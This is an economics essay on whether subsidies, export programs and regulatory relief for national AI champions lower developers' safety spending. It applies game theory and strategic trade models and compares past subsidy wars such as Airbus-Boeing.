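# Do Subsidies to National AI Champions Erode Spending on Safety?

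## What is a national AI champion, and how might support affect safety?

A national champion is a company that a government favours so that it can compete with foreign rivals. After the Second World War, several European governments steered orders, cheap loans and mergers toward one large domestic firm in computers, steel or aircraft, often because they feared American companies would otherwise take the market. Governments now do something similar for companies that build AI models, make AI chips or run data centres. The support may be a grant, cheap computing time, an export licence or an exemption from a rule. All of these are subsidies in the broad sense, because they lower the company's costs or raise its returns.

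In November 2026 the Trump administration was preparing a list of at least 25 American AI "national champions", including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026). The aim was to help them win business abroad against Chinese rivals. The US Commerce Department uses a similar phrase, "National Champion Enterprise", to mean a foreign firm that supplies the main hardware or the models in an American export package for that firm's own country.

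The worry about safety comes from the idea of a race, a contest in which the chance or size of the reward depends on being ahead of rivals. Officials describe AI exports this way. "This is a race America has to win," the Commerce official David Fogel said in July 2026, as the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Such talk conflates two races. In one, many companies compete for customers, and a late entrant can still do good business with a cheaper product. In the other, a handful of developers compete to build the most capable model first, and a lead of a few months may decide which of them gets the revenue, the staff and the next round of funding. The safety worry is mostly about the second race, because a developer that fears losing the lead can gain time by testing less.

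Safety spending is the money, compute and staff time that a developer uses to make a model less likely to cause serious harm. It pays for work such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, training it to refuse, studying its internal workings and monitoring it once customers have it. Whether support "erodes" this spending depends partly on whether it is measured as an amount or as a share of the total budget. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year, $50 million of it on safety, and state support then lets it spend $2 billion, with $80 million on safety. Safety spending has risen by 60%, but its share of the budget has fallen from 5% to 4%. The public is better protected if the danger from each new model stays roughly constant, but worse protected if the danger grows in step with the total budget. Neither measure includes the revenue a developer gives up when it holds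 back a finished model for two months of tests.

Economists analyse races by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In an invented example, two developers have models nearly ready for a market worth 100, and each can test for ten weeks or for two. If both test for the same length of time, they split the market. If only one cuts its tests to two weeks, it launches first and takes 80. A model tested for only two weeks is more likely to fail, so its developer also expects to lose an amount L through lawsuits, repairs and departing customers. The table gives one developer's payoff.

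| | Rival tests for ten weeks | Rival tests for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for ten weeks | 50 | 20 |
| Developer tests for two weeks | 80 − L | 50 − L |

A developer gains by cutting tests if 80 − L is more than 50 when its rival is careful, or if 50 − L is more than 20 when its rival is hasty. Both conditions reduce to L being below 30. If L is 10, each developer cuts its tests whatever the other does, and both end up with 40 instead of the 50 they would have received if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves all players worse off than joint restraint. If L is 40, both developers test for ten weeks without being required to.

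State support can change these numbers in several ways. A flat grant of 5 adds 5 to every cell, so it does not change any developer's choice, although it may help a company that could not otherwise afford ten weeks of tests. Help that doubles the market to 200 raises the threshold for L from 30 to 60, so a developer with L at 40, which was careful before, now cuts its tests. The exception is a developer whose losses from failure grow with its market, which is plausible for a company with a large reputation to protect. A promise of rescue that absorbs three quarters of the loss lowers L from 40 to 10, which also leads the developer to cut its tests. A payment conditional on ten weeks of testing makes the developer careful again once the payment exceeds 30 − L. The table leaves out the harm that a failed model does to everyone else, which economists would call the disaster externality, so even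 the careful outcome may involve less testing than the public would want.

### What each kind of support changes

Some support lowers the price of compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train, study and run their models. In December 2024 the Canadian government committed up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, to help it buy capacity in a new Canadian data center. The effect on safety is unclear because the same chips can train a larger model or run more tests on an existing one.

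Cash is the simplest form of support to describe, but recent American examples are only indirectly connected to AI developers. On 22 October 2026 the Commerce Department announced letters of intent with four companies for up to $389 million in research awards under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026), the companies are part of the supply chain for energy semiconductors. A letter of intent comes before a final award, so the companies may eventually receive less than this amount.

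A government can also supply cash in return for shares. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which it drew from grants it had already awarded. On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to a Public Wealth Fund, which would share the returns from AI with citizens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes more than a year of discussion with White House officials and a plan that needs no taxpayer money. In early July Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive,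 Sam Altman, was suggesting 5% stakes from all the leading AI companies. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), and at that point only OpenAI had made an offer.

A donated stake brings the company no money, so it is not a subsidy in itself. It could still affect safety, because a government that owns 5% of a developer loses a little money whenever its own regulators delay a release. The government may also become more willing to rescue the company. But a shareholder can sometimes get information that a regulator lacks, and might use it to press for more testing. Which effect is larger would depend on the government's voting rights and access to information, but published accounts of the talks mostly cover the size of the stake and who would share the returns.

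Export support raises a company's returns by opening foreign markets to it. It can take the form of finance, such as a public loan to a foreign buyer, or permission to export. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, a deal it valued at tens of billions of dollars. Up to 200,000 of the chips are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The other 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, so a licence that helps American chipmakers also equips another country's champion. The terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) cover physical and remote access to the chips and checks on who the customers are, but not what the buyers train on the chips or how they test it. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's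 current term for AI.)

With a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. The state need not spend anything at first, but the borrower can save a lot. If a guarantee cuts the interest rate on a $1 billion loan from 9% to 5%, the borrower saves $40 million a year, and taxpayers take on the risk that the lender was charging for. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy gave a $1.6 billion loan guarantee to a transmission subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power, for power lines that will partly serve the growth in data centers. AI developers have been less successful. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied within a day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Altman said that OpenAI neither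 had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers. A guarantee affects the L in the table more directly than any other kind of support, because its purpose is to move losses onto someone else.

Regulatory relief means waiving or weakening a rule that a company would otherwise pay to obey. A recent example is the chip export rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security scheduled for publication on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and certain reporting requirements are met. The bureau has put no dollar figure on this exemption, but it helps American cloud companies because local competitors in Kuala Lumpur or São Paulo have to bear the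 paperwork and delay of licensing. The same rule restricts exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other countries of concern, which raises costs for the champions' main rivals. Neither provision weakens a safety rule, whereas relief from a duty to test or report on models would save money by reducing safety spending.

### The American export program

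The largest current champions scheme is the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department now calls the American SI Exports Program. It carries out a July 2025 executive order on exporting the American "AI technology stack", and Commerce published the terms in the Federal Register (2026) on 10 April. Groups of companies apply with a package that must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, AI models, cybersecurity and finished applications. An American company must lead each group, and no company from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, may join. Commerce presumes the hardware is American enough if at least 51% of its value is US content, and it normally requires that Americans own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model.

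The International Trade Administration (2026), the Commerce branch that runs the program, said the department received 78 applications by the 30 June deadline. Fogel said this was three times what officials had expected, and officials said they worried that they had too few staff to do the work. Commerce had meant to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, four and a half months after the deadline. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead these consortia, and several lead more than one, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Commerce also scheduled a second route for 30 November, for groups that form around a single foreign deal and want to supply only the layers that deal needs.

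The selected groups get less support than the word "champion" suggests. American commercial diplomats offer their packages to foreign buyers from a menu. A package may also get priority in export-licence reviews and in referrals to federal lenders (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Applicants could say what further help they would find useful. The department's examples included direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance, but it attached no sums to them. According to the notice, designation does not guarantee financing, a licence or a sale.

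Model safety plays almost no part in the published terms. Commerce weighs four things: compliance with the program's requirements, the aims of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. Applicants must describe their privacy and security measures and name the cybersecurity standards those measures would meet. These measures serve safety in one way, because a thief who steals a model can strip out its safeguards. But a developer could meet all these terms with a model it had barely tested for dangerous abilities. A future official could read the phrase "other risk-mitigation considerations", which appears under national security, to include such tests, but the notice does not require that reading.

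Two other terms affect how the program could change a race. Commerce set no limit on the number of packages and promised to designate every proposal it finds to be in the national interest, so it is backing an industry against foreign competition and leaving American companies to compete with each other as before. Designation also gives no immunity from antitrust law, so consortium members that wanted to agree on longer testing before release would get no legal protection from the program.

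How much government support changes is open to dispute. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the administration must use the program as economic statecraft, not as a vehicle for approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If a deal would have gone through without support, the support cannot have made the race faster, and it cannot have paid for extra safety work except through money it saved the company. The effect of support on safety spending should likewise be judged by its additionality, meaning the spending it causes beyond what the company would have done anyway.

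### Champions at the frontier and champions for independence

Some governments back a company so that it can lead the world. Others want a domestic supplier in case foreign ones raise their prices, cut off access or obey another government's orders. This second kind of company can succeed with models that are years behind the best. For example, a hospital system that wants its records processed in its own country needs a model that is good enough and legally secure, so its supplier has no particular reason to skip tests to beat OpenAI to a release.

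China has champions of both sorts, and sometimes one company is both. In January 2025 it set up a national AI industry investment fund with capital of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, built its early models with money from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, but has since received official favour in another form. In October 2026, as Stan notes in the article on the champions list, Chinese state media said that Beijing had cleared DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, to take their models overseas. Such a clearance costs the treasury nothing, and it has value only because the government could have refused it. China sets its main requirements through general regulation, which applies whether or not a developer receives state money. Since August 2023, developers of generative AI services for the public that could sway opinion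 have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These reviews concentrate on forbidden content rather than on whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for a unit that would create national champions and maximise the country's stake in frontier AI. In June 2025, ministers backed the resulting Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, a large sum for a start-up but a small one for a company trying to train a leading model. The unit's early spending, however, has been further from the frontier. One of its first commitments, of up to £8 million, went to OpenBind, a project that produces data on how drugs attach to proteins. The government pays for tests of frontier models through a separate body, the AI Security Institute.

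Canada made a similar division. In its 2024 budget, the government set aside C$2 billion for compute, the source of Cohere's support, and C$50 million for a new AI safety institute, a ratio of 40 to 1. The comparison is rough, because Cohere and other recipients also do safety work, and a model for office documents needs less of it than one that can find flaws in banking software. Still, the division shows that the government expected safety work to happen in a public institute alongside the companies.

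South Korea's program is harder to classify. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build domestic foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, and planned to eliminate teams at intervals until the strongest remained. It dropped two in January 2026. The stated purpose was independence from foreign suppliers, yet the ministry asked for models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, which requires the teams to keep pace with the leaders. The eliminations also make the teams compete with each other. Unless the judges also score safety, a team that spends a month on safety tests may lose its state-funded chips to one that spent the month improving its benchmark scores.

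A champion built for independence can still affect the contest for the lead. It buys chips and cloud services from the leading companies, which adds to their revenue. If it publishes its model for anyone to download, competitors can build on it. If it improves quickly enough, a leader may treat it as a threat. But these effects are indirect, and the case that subsidies speed up a dangerous race is much stronger for OpenAI or DeepSeek than for Cohere. Even the American export list is mixed in this respect. Salesforce's package combines its own xGen models with models from other companies, and Salesforce mainly wants to gain government customers from it.

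### How support could raise or lower safety spending

For a developer at or near the frontier, support could act through at least six channels. The first two favour safety.

- It can free money for safety. A company short of cash or chips tends to cut work that brings in no revenue, and a grant or cheap compute may let it restore that work.
- It can widen a safe lead. A developer a year ahead can spend three months on extra tests and still launch first, which a developer one month ahead cannot do.
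- It can fund faster development. The same money buys larger training runs, and these produce more capable models that need more safety work in less time.
- It can bring in rivals. A newcomer with state backing, or a follower that catches up, removes the slack that the leader was using for tests.
- It can provoke matching support. If a rival government answers with similar sums, the gap between the companies returns to where it was, and both now move faster.
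- It can shield a company from the cost of failure. A developer that expects a rescue, or a lenient regulator, has less to lose from a model that goes wrong.

Several channels can operate at once, and one measure can both help and harm safety. For example, the new American limits on renting compute to Chinese companies may well lengthen the American lead over China, and supporters of such controls could say that this gives developers more time for safety. But each company makes its own decision about testing, and OpenAI compares its release date with Anthropic's and Google's as well as with DeepSeek's. If three American developers are within weeks of one another, a national lead of a year gives none of them extra time for testing, unless they can agree to use it that way or a common rule makes all of them wait.

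## Why do governments keep subsidizing when rivals do the same?

Governments often subsidize companies even when a rival government will match the subsidy, though matched subsidies seem to leave both treasuries poorer and neither company ahead. Economists using traditional trade theory could explain this only as the result of lobbying. In that theory, competition drives prices down to cost, so an export subsidy only gives foreign buyers a discount. In the early 1980s, economists began to study trade in markets with only a few sellers, where prices stay above cost and countries can compete for the profit. They called the field strategic trade policy, and its central idea is profit shifting, the use of policy to move profit from foreign firms to domestic ones.

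### Two exporters and two governments

*Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) sets out the standard model. Two countries have one firm each, and the firms make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. Each government first announces a subsidy for every unit its firm exports. The firms then choose their outputs simultaneously, each correctly anticipating the other's choice, and the price adjusts to clear the market. Economists call this kind of rivalry Cournot competition.

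To illustrate how the subsidy works, suppose the price is a minus the two firms' total output, each unit costs c to make, and a − c is 12. A firm's margin on each unit is then 12 minus total output. If its rival produces y, the firm earns most by producing (12 − y)/2, because beyond that point it loses more from the lower price on all its sales than it gains from the extra sales. Both firms follow this rule only when each produces 4. The margin is then 4, and each country earns 4 × 4 = 16.

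If one government pays its firm 2.4 per unit, the firm's best output becomes (14.4 − y)/2, which is larger than before for any given y. The rival expects the extra output to lower the price, so it cuts the last few units that are no longer worth making. Each firm's output is the best response to the other's when the subsidized firm produces 5.6 and its rival 3.2, which leaves a margin of 3.2 per unit. After paying for the subsidy, the first country earns 5.6 × 3.2 = 17.92, and the other earns 3.2 × 3.2 = 10.24.

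The payment adds nothing to the country's income, since taxpayers lose what the firm receives. The whole gain comes from the rival's cut in output. Without the subsidy, the firm could not have caused that cut by announcing that it would produce 5.6. The rival knows that if it responded by cutting its output to 3.2, the firm would earn more by producing 4.4. With the subsidy, 5.6 is the firm's best choice, so the rival has to expect it.

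If the other government stays passive, the most profitable subsidy in the example is 3, not 2.4. Brander's (1995) survey of the field, *Strategic Trade Policy*, gives the best subsidy as a/4 − c/2 + c\*/4, where c\* is the foreign firm's unit cost. With equal costs, as in the example, this is a quarter of a − c, or 3. The home firm then produces 6, the rival produces 3, and the home country earns 18. Under this formula, a struggling company warrants a smaller subsidy. If the home firm's unit cost were 4 higher than its rival's, the best subsidy would fall from 3 to 1, because each extra unit sold would earn less. A country whose developer is well behind the leaders therefore needs some other reason to support it, such as security of supply.

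The argument depends on the rival producing less when the home firm produces more. Economists call two firms' choices strategic substitutes when one firm doing more makes the other want to do less, and strategic complements when it makes the other want to do more. Outputs are usually substitutes, while prices are usually complements because a firm can charge more when its competitor does. Brander shows that the case for a subsidy depends on whether the rival's activity hurts the home firm and on how the rival responds. When the activity does hurt the home firm, a subsidy benefits the home country if the rival responds by doing less, but the home government should tax its own firm's activity if the rival responds by doing more.

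### What happens when both governments subsidize

The second government has the same incentives as the first. In the example, a government's best subsidy is a quarter of the difference between 12 and the other government's subsidy. If one pays 2.4, the other's best subsidy is (12 − 2.4)/4, which is also 2.4. The table gives one country's income after paying for any subsidy.

| | Rival government pays nothing | Rival government pays 2.4 |
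|---|---|---|
| Government pays nothing | 16 | 10.24 |
| Government pays 2.4 | 17.92 | 11.52 |

Each country does better by subsidizing, whatever the other does, but when both subsidize, each earns 11.52 instead of the 16 it would earn if neither did. Governments therefore face a prisoner's dilemma like the one developers face when deciding how long to test. Even a government that understands the dilemma has no reason to stop alone, because its country's income would fall from 11.52 to 10.24. Governments have matched each other's support in industries such as aircraft and semiconductors, though we can't tell from the model how much of that came from this incentive and how much from politics.

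The politics also favour subsidies, because the firms do much better than their countries. If only one government pays a subsidy of 2.4 per unit, its firm's profit rises from 16 to 31.36, a gain of 15.36, while the country gains only 1.92. If both pay, each firm makes 23.04, still 7.04 more than without subsidies, but each country loses 4.48. A company therefore has good reason to lobby for subsidies even when a subsidy war would leave its own country worse off. Brander and Spencer warned that any respectable argument for subsidies could encourage such wasteful lobbying.

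Buyers in other countries gain when both governments subsidize. Total output rises from 8 to 9.6 and the price falls by 1.6. The buyers' benefit, meaning what they would have been willing to pay above the price, grows by 14.08, while the two exporting countries together lose 8.96, so the world as a whole gains 5.12. Brander and Spencer also let the importing country impose a tariff. In their version with straight-line demand and constant costs, the exporters' subsidies raised the importer's tariff revenue by 30%, so foreign taxpayers were in effect funding the importer's treasury.

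Brander and Spencer call the outcome "jointly suboptimal", meaning suboptimal for the countries that produce the good. In the example, those countries would together do best by taxing exports at 3 per unit. Each firm would then produce 3, as if the two belonged to a cartel, and each country would earn 18 at the buyers' expense. An agreement to stop subsidizing AI could likewise benefit American and Chinese taxpayers while making AI more expensive for everyone else. The case that it would help the world has to rest on something the model leaves out, such as the danger from the product. Repeated dealings or a treaty might keep countries from subsidizing, but Brander and Spencer expected any agreement to need regular reinforcement because each side would gain by cheating.

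The gain from subsidizing is also easily lost. Raising a dollar in tax costs the economy more than a dollar because taxes discourage work and investment. Brander cites estimates of between $1.17 and $1.56. In the example, even a small subsidy no longer benefits the country once this cost reaches $1.33. At $1.17, the best subsidy against a passive rival falls from 3 to about 1, and the country's gain falls from 2 to about 0.3. Foreign shareholders also reduce the country's gain, because their share of the profit goes abroad. If they own more than a quarter of the firm in the example, the government does better not to subsidize it.

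### Subsidizing research instead of sales

Few governments pay AI developers for each unit they export. They are more likely to help with chips, data centers or research. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) models this kind of support in three stages. Governments first set a research subsidy, firms then decide how much research to do to lower their production costs, and finally the firms choose how much to produce.

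In the model, a firm does research both to reduce its own costs and to make its rival expect a stronger competitor and produce less. The second reason leads firms to do more research than they need to produce their output at the lowest cost, even without government involvement. A subsidy increases the home firm's research further and normally leads the foreign firm to do less. The best subsidy per unit of research equals the profit the home firm gains from the foreign firm's cutback.

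Both governments subsidize in equilibrium, and if the two countries are similar, both earn less than they would without subsidies. Buyers again gain from lower prices. Spencer and Brander predicted that a government will support its industry if no other government does, but will be willing to negotiate limits once others retaliate.

If governments can also subsidize exports, each does best to subsidize exports and tax research instead. The export subsidy wins market share directly, and the tax removes the excess research firms would otherwise do to win it. Spencer and Brander thought the case with research subsidies alone was more realistic, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty of the time, restricted export subsidies. They predicted that loosening those restrictions would lead governments to subsidize exports more and research less. Trade rules that block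 one kind of support can push governments toward another, and for AI this could mean more public money for research, the stage that produces more capable models.

### When a subsidy becomes the wrong policy

Eaton and Grossman (1983), in *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy Under Oligopoly*, showed that a country can gain by taxing exports instead of subsidizing them if firms compete by setting prices. When a home firm and a foreign firm sell similar but not identical products and the home firm charges more, the foreign firm can raise its price too without losing many customers, and both make more profit. But the home firm's promise to charge a high price isn't credible on its own, because the home firm would want to undercut its rival once the rival had raised its price. An export tax makes the promise credible by raising the home firm's costs. The foreign firm then raises its price, and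 the home country's income, including the tax revenue, goes up.

Eaton and Grossman explained both results by what firms expect of each other. A firm choosing its output assumes its rival's output is fixed. This is too pessimistic, since the rival would cut back if the firm expanded, and a subsidy corrects for it by making the firm more aggressive. A firm choosing its price assumes its rival's price is fixed. This is too optimistic, since the rival would match a price cut, and a tax corrects for it. If there is one home firm and it judges its rivals' reactions correctly, the government does best to leave trade alone.

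A government therefore had to know how firms competed before it could tell whether to subsidize or tax them. The trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati thought many of the theory's architects found this need for information so daunting that policymakers "had better leave it alone".

Etro (2011), in *Endogenous Market Structures and Strategic Trade Policy*, argued that if new firms can enter freely, a subsidy benefits the country that grants it whether firms compete on price or quantity. An export tax no longer helps, because the higher prices attract entrants until the extra profit is gone.

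To illustrate Etro's quantity model, suppose entering the market costs 6 and making x units costs a further x²/2. Firms enter until they break even, each producing 2 units at a price of 4. A subsidy of 4 per unit leads the home firm to produce 4 units. One foreign firm leaves, so total output and the price do not change. The home country earns revenue of 16 and has production and entry costs of 14, leaving it with 2 instead of nothing.

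No foreign country loses, because the firm that left was making no profit. Several governments can subsidize at once without hurting one another, so this version has no prisoner's dilemma. The maximum number depends on the size of the market, and the remaining governments choose free trade. Etro also found that if every extra unit costs the same to make and the firms sell identical products, the best subsidy is large enough to keep all other firms out.

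### Which assumptions fit AI developers?

Developers often cut the prices of their models, but they can serve only as many customers as their chips allow, and they have to order chips and build data centers well in advance. *Strategic Trade Policies with Endogenous Mode of Competition* (Maggi, 1996) models firms that choose capacity and then prices. It finds that the more important the limits on capacity, the closer the outcome comes to Cournot competition, and that capacity subsidies can raise a country's income whichever form competition takes. *Robust Rules for Industrial Policy in Open Economies* (Leahy and Neary, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion about investment subsidies, with exceptions only for rather contrived demand and cost curves. Strategic trade theory therefore makes its strongest case for subsidizing compute, since compute is a developer's capacity.

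The assumption of one firm per country fits much less well, since the United States and China each have several developers. Brander reports work by the economist Avinash Dixit on this problem, in which a subsidy to all the home firms makes each expand partly at the expense of the others, and that part of the expansion does not benefit the country. With the numbers used above, but three home firms facing one foreign firm, the home country earns 17.28 if its government does nothing. A subsidy of 1 per unit would reduce this to 15.12, while an export tax of 1 would raise it to 18. The American export program supports a whole industry, so on this reasoning much of its benefit could go to foreign customers. However, research that spreads between American companies would count in favour of a subsidy, because the country keeps a benefit that the company paying for the research does not.

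A scarcity of scientists can also limit what subsidies achieve. In a model by Dixit and Gene Grossman that Brander describes, several industries draw on a fixed supply of scientists. If one industry expands, another has to shrink, so a uniform subsidy to a set of similar industries gains nothing. Experienced AI researchers and advanced chips are also scarce. A government can escape the limit by attracting scientists from abroad. Brander cites a study by Ulph and Winters in which research subsidies to high-tech industry were worthwhile because they did this. But the other country then loses scientists as well as sales, which gives it more reason to respond.

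The order of events also matters, since a subsidy shifts profit only if the government commits to it before the firms make their choices. Brander describes a model by Carmichael in which exporters set their prices first. It was inspired by testimony that firms such as Boeing did this before the US Export-Import Bank decided how much to subsidize their foreign customers. In the model, a government that wants to maximize national income offsets any price increase with a larger subsidy. Exporters know this and charge more, and the country would lose nothing by abolishing the program. AI developers that commit to data centers and then ask for public help put their governments in a similar position, and help that arrives so late may not change what a rival does.

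The least clear point is how developers respond to one another's research. Spencer and Brander's case for a research subsidy holds only if a rival does less research when the home firm does more. The large AI developers have tended to increase their spending together. Each may be reacting to the others, in which case the argument for a subsidy becomes an argument for a tax, or they may all expect demand to grow.

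Models of research races disagree about whether a government should subsidize its own firms. Etro considered a patent race in which each firm keeps paying for research until one makes the discovery and takes the prize. With a fixed number of firms, more effort by one makes the others try harder, so even a government that cares only about its own country should tax research to slow the spending. With free entry, it should subsidize. *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Battles for Monopoly* found a national incentive to subsidize research whenever the winner takes the whole market. Where the firms share the market, Staiger and Bagwell (1990), in *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Oligopolistic Industries*, found that this incentive disappears if research changes only how uncertain a firm's costs are and not their average. By Brander's rule, the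 disagreement about races is over whether a developer gives up or speeds up when its rival pulls ahead. I would guess that the leading AI developers mostly speed up while they still think they can win, but the trade models cannot establish whether they do.

Free entry describes the frontier poorly, because a newcomer needs billions of dollars of compute to compete. It fits the market for smaller, cheaper models better, since a company can start from a model that someone else has published. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore most plausible for subsidies to the few developers trying to build the most capable models. A subsidy to a company that sells document tools to hospitals may be closer to the case Etro describes, in which the subsidy displaces a foreign firm that was barely breaking even.

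### Relief from safety rules

Economists have studied regulatory relief as a substitute for export subsidies mainly in the case of pollution rules. *Optimal environmental policy differentials in open economies under emissions constraints* (Withagen, Florax and Mulatu, 2007) summarizes the basic result, which Scott Barrett and Peter Kennedy each published in 1994. When one home firm and one foreign firm compete on quantity in a third market, a government does best for its own country by charging its firm less for pollution than the damage the pollution causes. This means leaving the rule loose enough that another dollar spent on compliance would still prevent more than a dollar of harm.

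Price competition reverses this result as well, and governments then make their rules too strict. But Ulph (1994), in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, found that if firms also use research to gain an advantage, governments that tax emissions set the tax too low even under price competition.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, 3 of each firm's unit cost comes from obeying a safety rule. If one government waives the rule, its firm produces 6 and the rival cuts back to 3. The waiving country's profit rises from 16 to 36, and the other country's falls to 9. If both governments waive the rule, each country makes 25. A subsidy of 3 per unit would have produced the same outputs as the one-sided waiver, but the treasury would have paid 18, leaving the country with 18 of the 36. The waiver looks twice as good because the lost safety does not appear in any budget.

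Waiving the rule allows the harm it was preventing. Suppose each waiver causes expected harm of 16, which the two countries share equally. These numbers are also illustrative. The table shows one country's profit minus its share of the harm.

| | Rival government keeps the rule | Rival government waives the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps the rule | 16 | 1 |
| Government waives the rule | 28 | 9 |

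Each government does better by waiving the rule, whatever the other does, so both waive it and end up with 9 instead of 16. Sharing the harm strengthens the temptation to waive, because the waiving country keeps the extra profit and bears only half the damage. The dilemma holds for any harm per waiver between 9 and 32. Below 9, both countries gain from dropping the rule, which suggests its burden on them outweighed its benefit. Above 40, neither government would waive the rule even if the other kept it.

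When both governments waive the rule, buyers gain 18 from lower prices, more than the 14 that the two exporting countries lose. The waivers make the world worse off only if each causes harm of more than 18. This calculation assumes that all the harm falls on the exporters, but an AI system that helped someone make a weapon or attack a power grid could do damage anywhere, including in the countries that benefited from the lower prices.

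A more serious difficulty in applying this example to AI is that it treats safety as a cost of every unit sold. Some safety work is like that, such as running a filter on each customer request. But a developer pays for testing before release once per AI model, however many customers the model later has. Waiving this fixed cost raises the developer's profit without changing its most profitable output, so in the Brander-Spencer model it takes no sales from a rival. The main advantage of skipping the tests is an earlier launch, which the Brander-Spencer model cannot capture because all its firms sell at the same time.

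A limit on total harm would also change a government's incentives. When a country has a binding cap on its emissions, leniency toward exporters means stricter treatment of everyone else. Withagen and colleagues found that such leniency can lower national welfare and even the exporters' own profits. No comparable cap exists for the risks from AI, so a government that relaxes a rule for its champion does not have to tighten one elsewhere.

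### What the models leave out

The simplest way to add safety to the subsidy example is to assume each unit of output causes some expected harm. Matched subsidies raised total output by 1.6 and made the world better off by 5.12, so they would do more harm than good if each extra unit caused expected harm of more than 3.2. This threshold shows when a subsidy war is dangerous, but not how much developers spend on safety. If the law fixed safety spending per unit, the subsidies would raise total safety spending by a fifth, in line with output. If developers could choose, they might spend the money on more tests or cut the tests to launch sooner.

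Models like Spencer and Brander's explain well why governments escalate their support even when they would all prefer to stop. Whether the escalation erodes safety spending depends on how developers divide their money between capability and safety, so answering that question requires a model that includes this choice. Spencer and Brander's research model does not include it, because all research in the model lowers costs and none of it makes the product safer.

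## What happened in past subsidy wars?

Brander and Spencer's model makes three predictions that past subsidy wars can test. Rival governments should match each other's support, a subsidy should move market share toward the country that pays it, and the paying countries should end up jointly worse off than if none of them had paid. The third prediction is the hardest to check because it requires estimating what the industry would have looked like without the subsidies. Economists have carefully estimated this for Chinese shipbuilding, but the evidence on aircraft and chips is patchier.

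### Airbus and Boeing

The French and West German governments set up Airbus in 1970 to compete with the American companies that then made most of the world's large airliners. Its main support has been launch aid, in which a government lends part of the cost of developing an aircraft and Airbus repays the loan through a charge on each plane it sells. Airbus may never repay in full if the plane sells badly, so the loan also insures it against poor sales. In the United States, NASA and the Pentagon paid for research that Boeing could use in its airliners, and several states, above all Washington, cut Boeing's taxes.

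In 1992 the United States and Europe agreed to cap launch aid at a third of an aircraft's development cost and to limit indirect support such as research contracts. By the next decade Airbus was delivering more aircraft than its American rivals, as Rogelberg recounts in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (2026). The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2004, and each filed a case against the other at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

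The United States and the EU each won a WTO case against the other's aircraft subsidies. By the American count, European governments had given Airbus $18 billion in subsidized finance, while a WTO panel put American subsidies to Boeing at $5.3 billion or more. Neither side changed its support enough to satisfy the WTO, which in 2019 authorized the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods and a year later let the EU do the same to $4 billion of American goods, as Blenkinsop reported. The tariffs were 15% on aircraft and 25% on the other targeted goods, including cheese, spirits and tractors. American importers paid about $2.2 billion in duties and European importers about $1.1 billion, according to EUbusiness, so companies with no connection to aviation bore much of the cost. The pressure had some effect on the subsidies. In 2020 Washington state repealed Boeing's main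 tax break, and Airbus agreed to pay France and Spain more interest on the launch aid for its A350 jet.

In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years. They promised to provide public finance for large airliners only on market terms and agreed to work together to counter China's support for its aircraft industry, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021). They expected to settle the whole dispute in that time, but had not done so when the term ended in July 2026. MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026) reports that the EU kept its tariffs suspended from 11 July, with an option to review the decision if relations with Washington changed. Washington made no formal announcement, but it did not bring its tariffs back.

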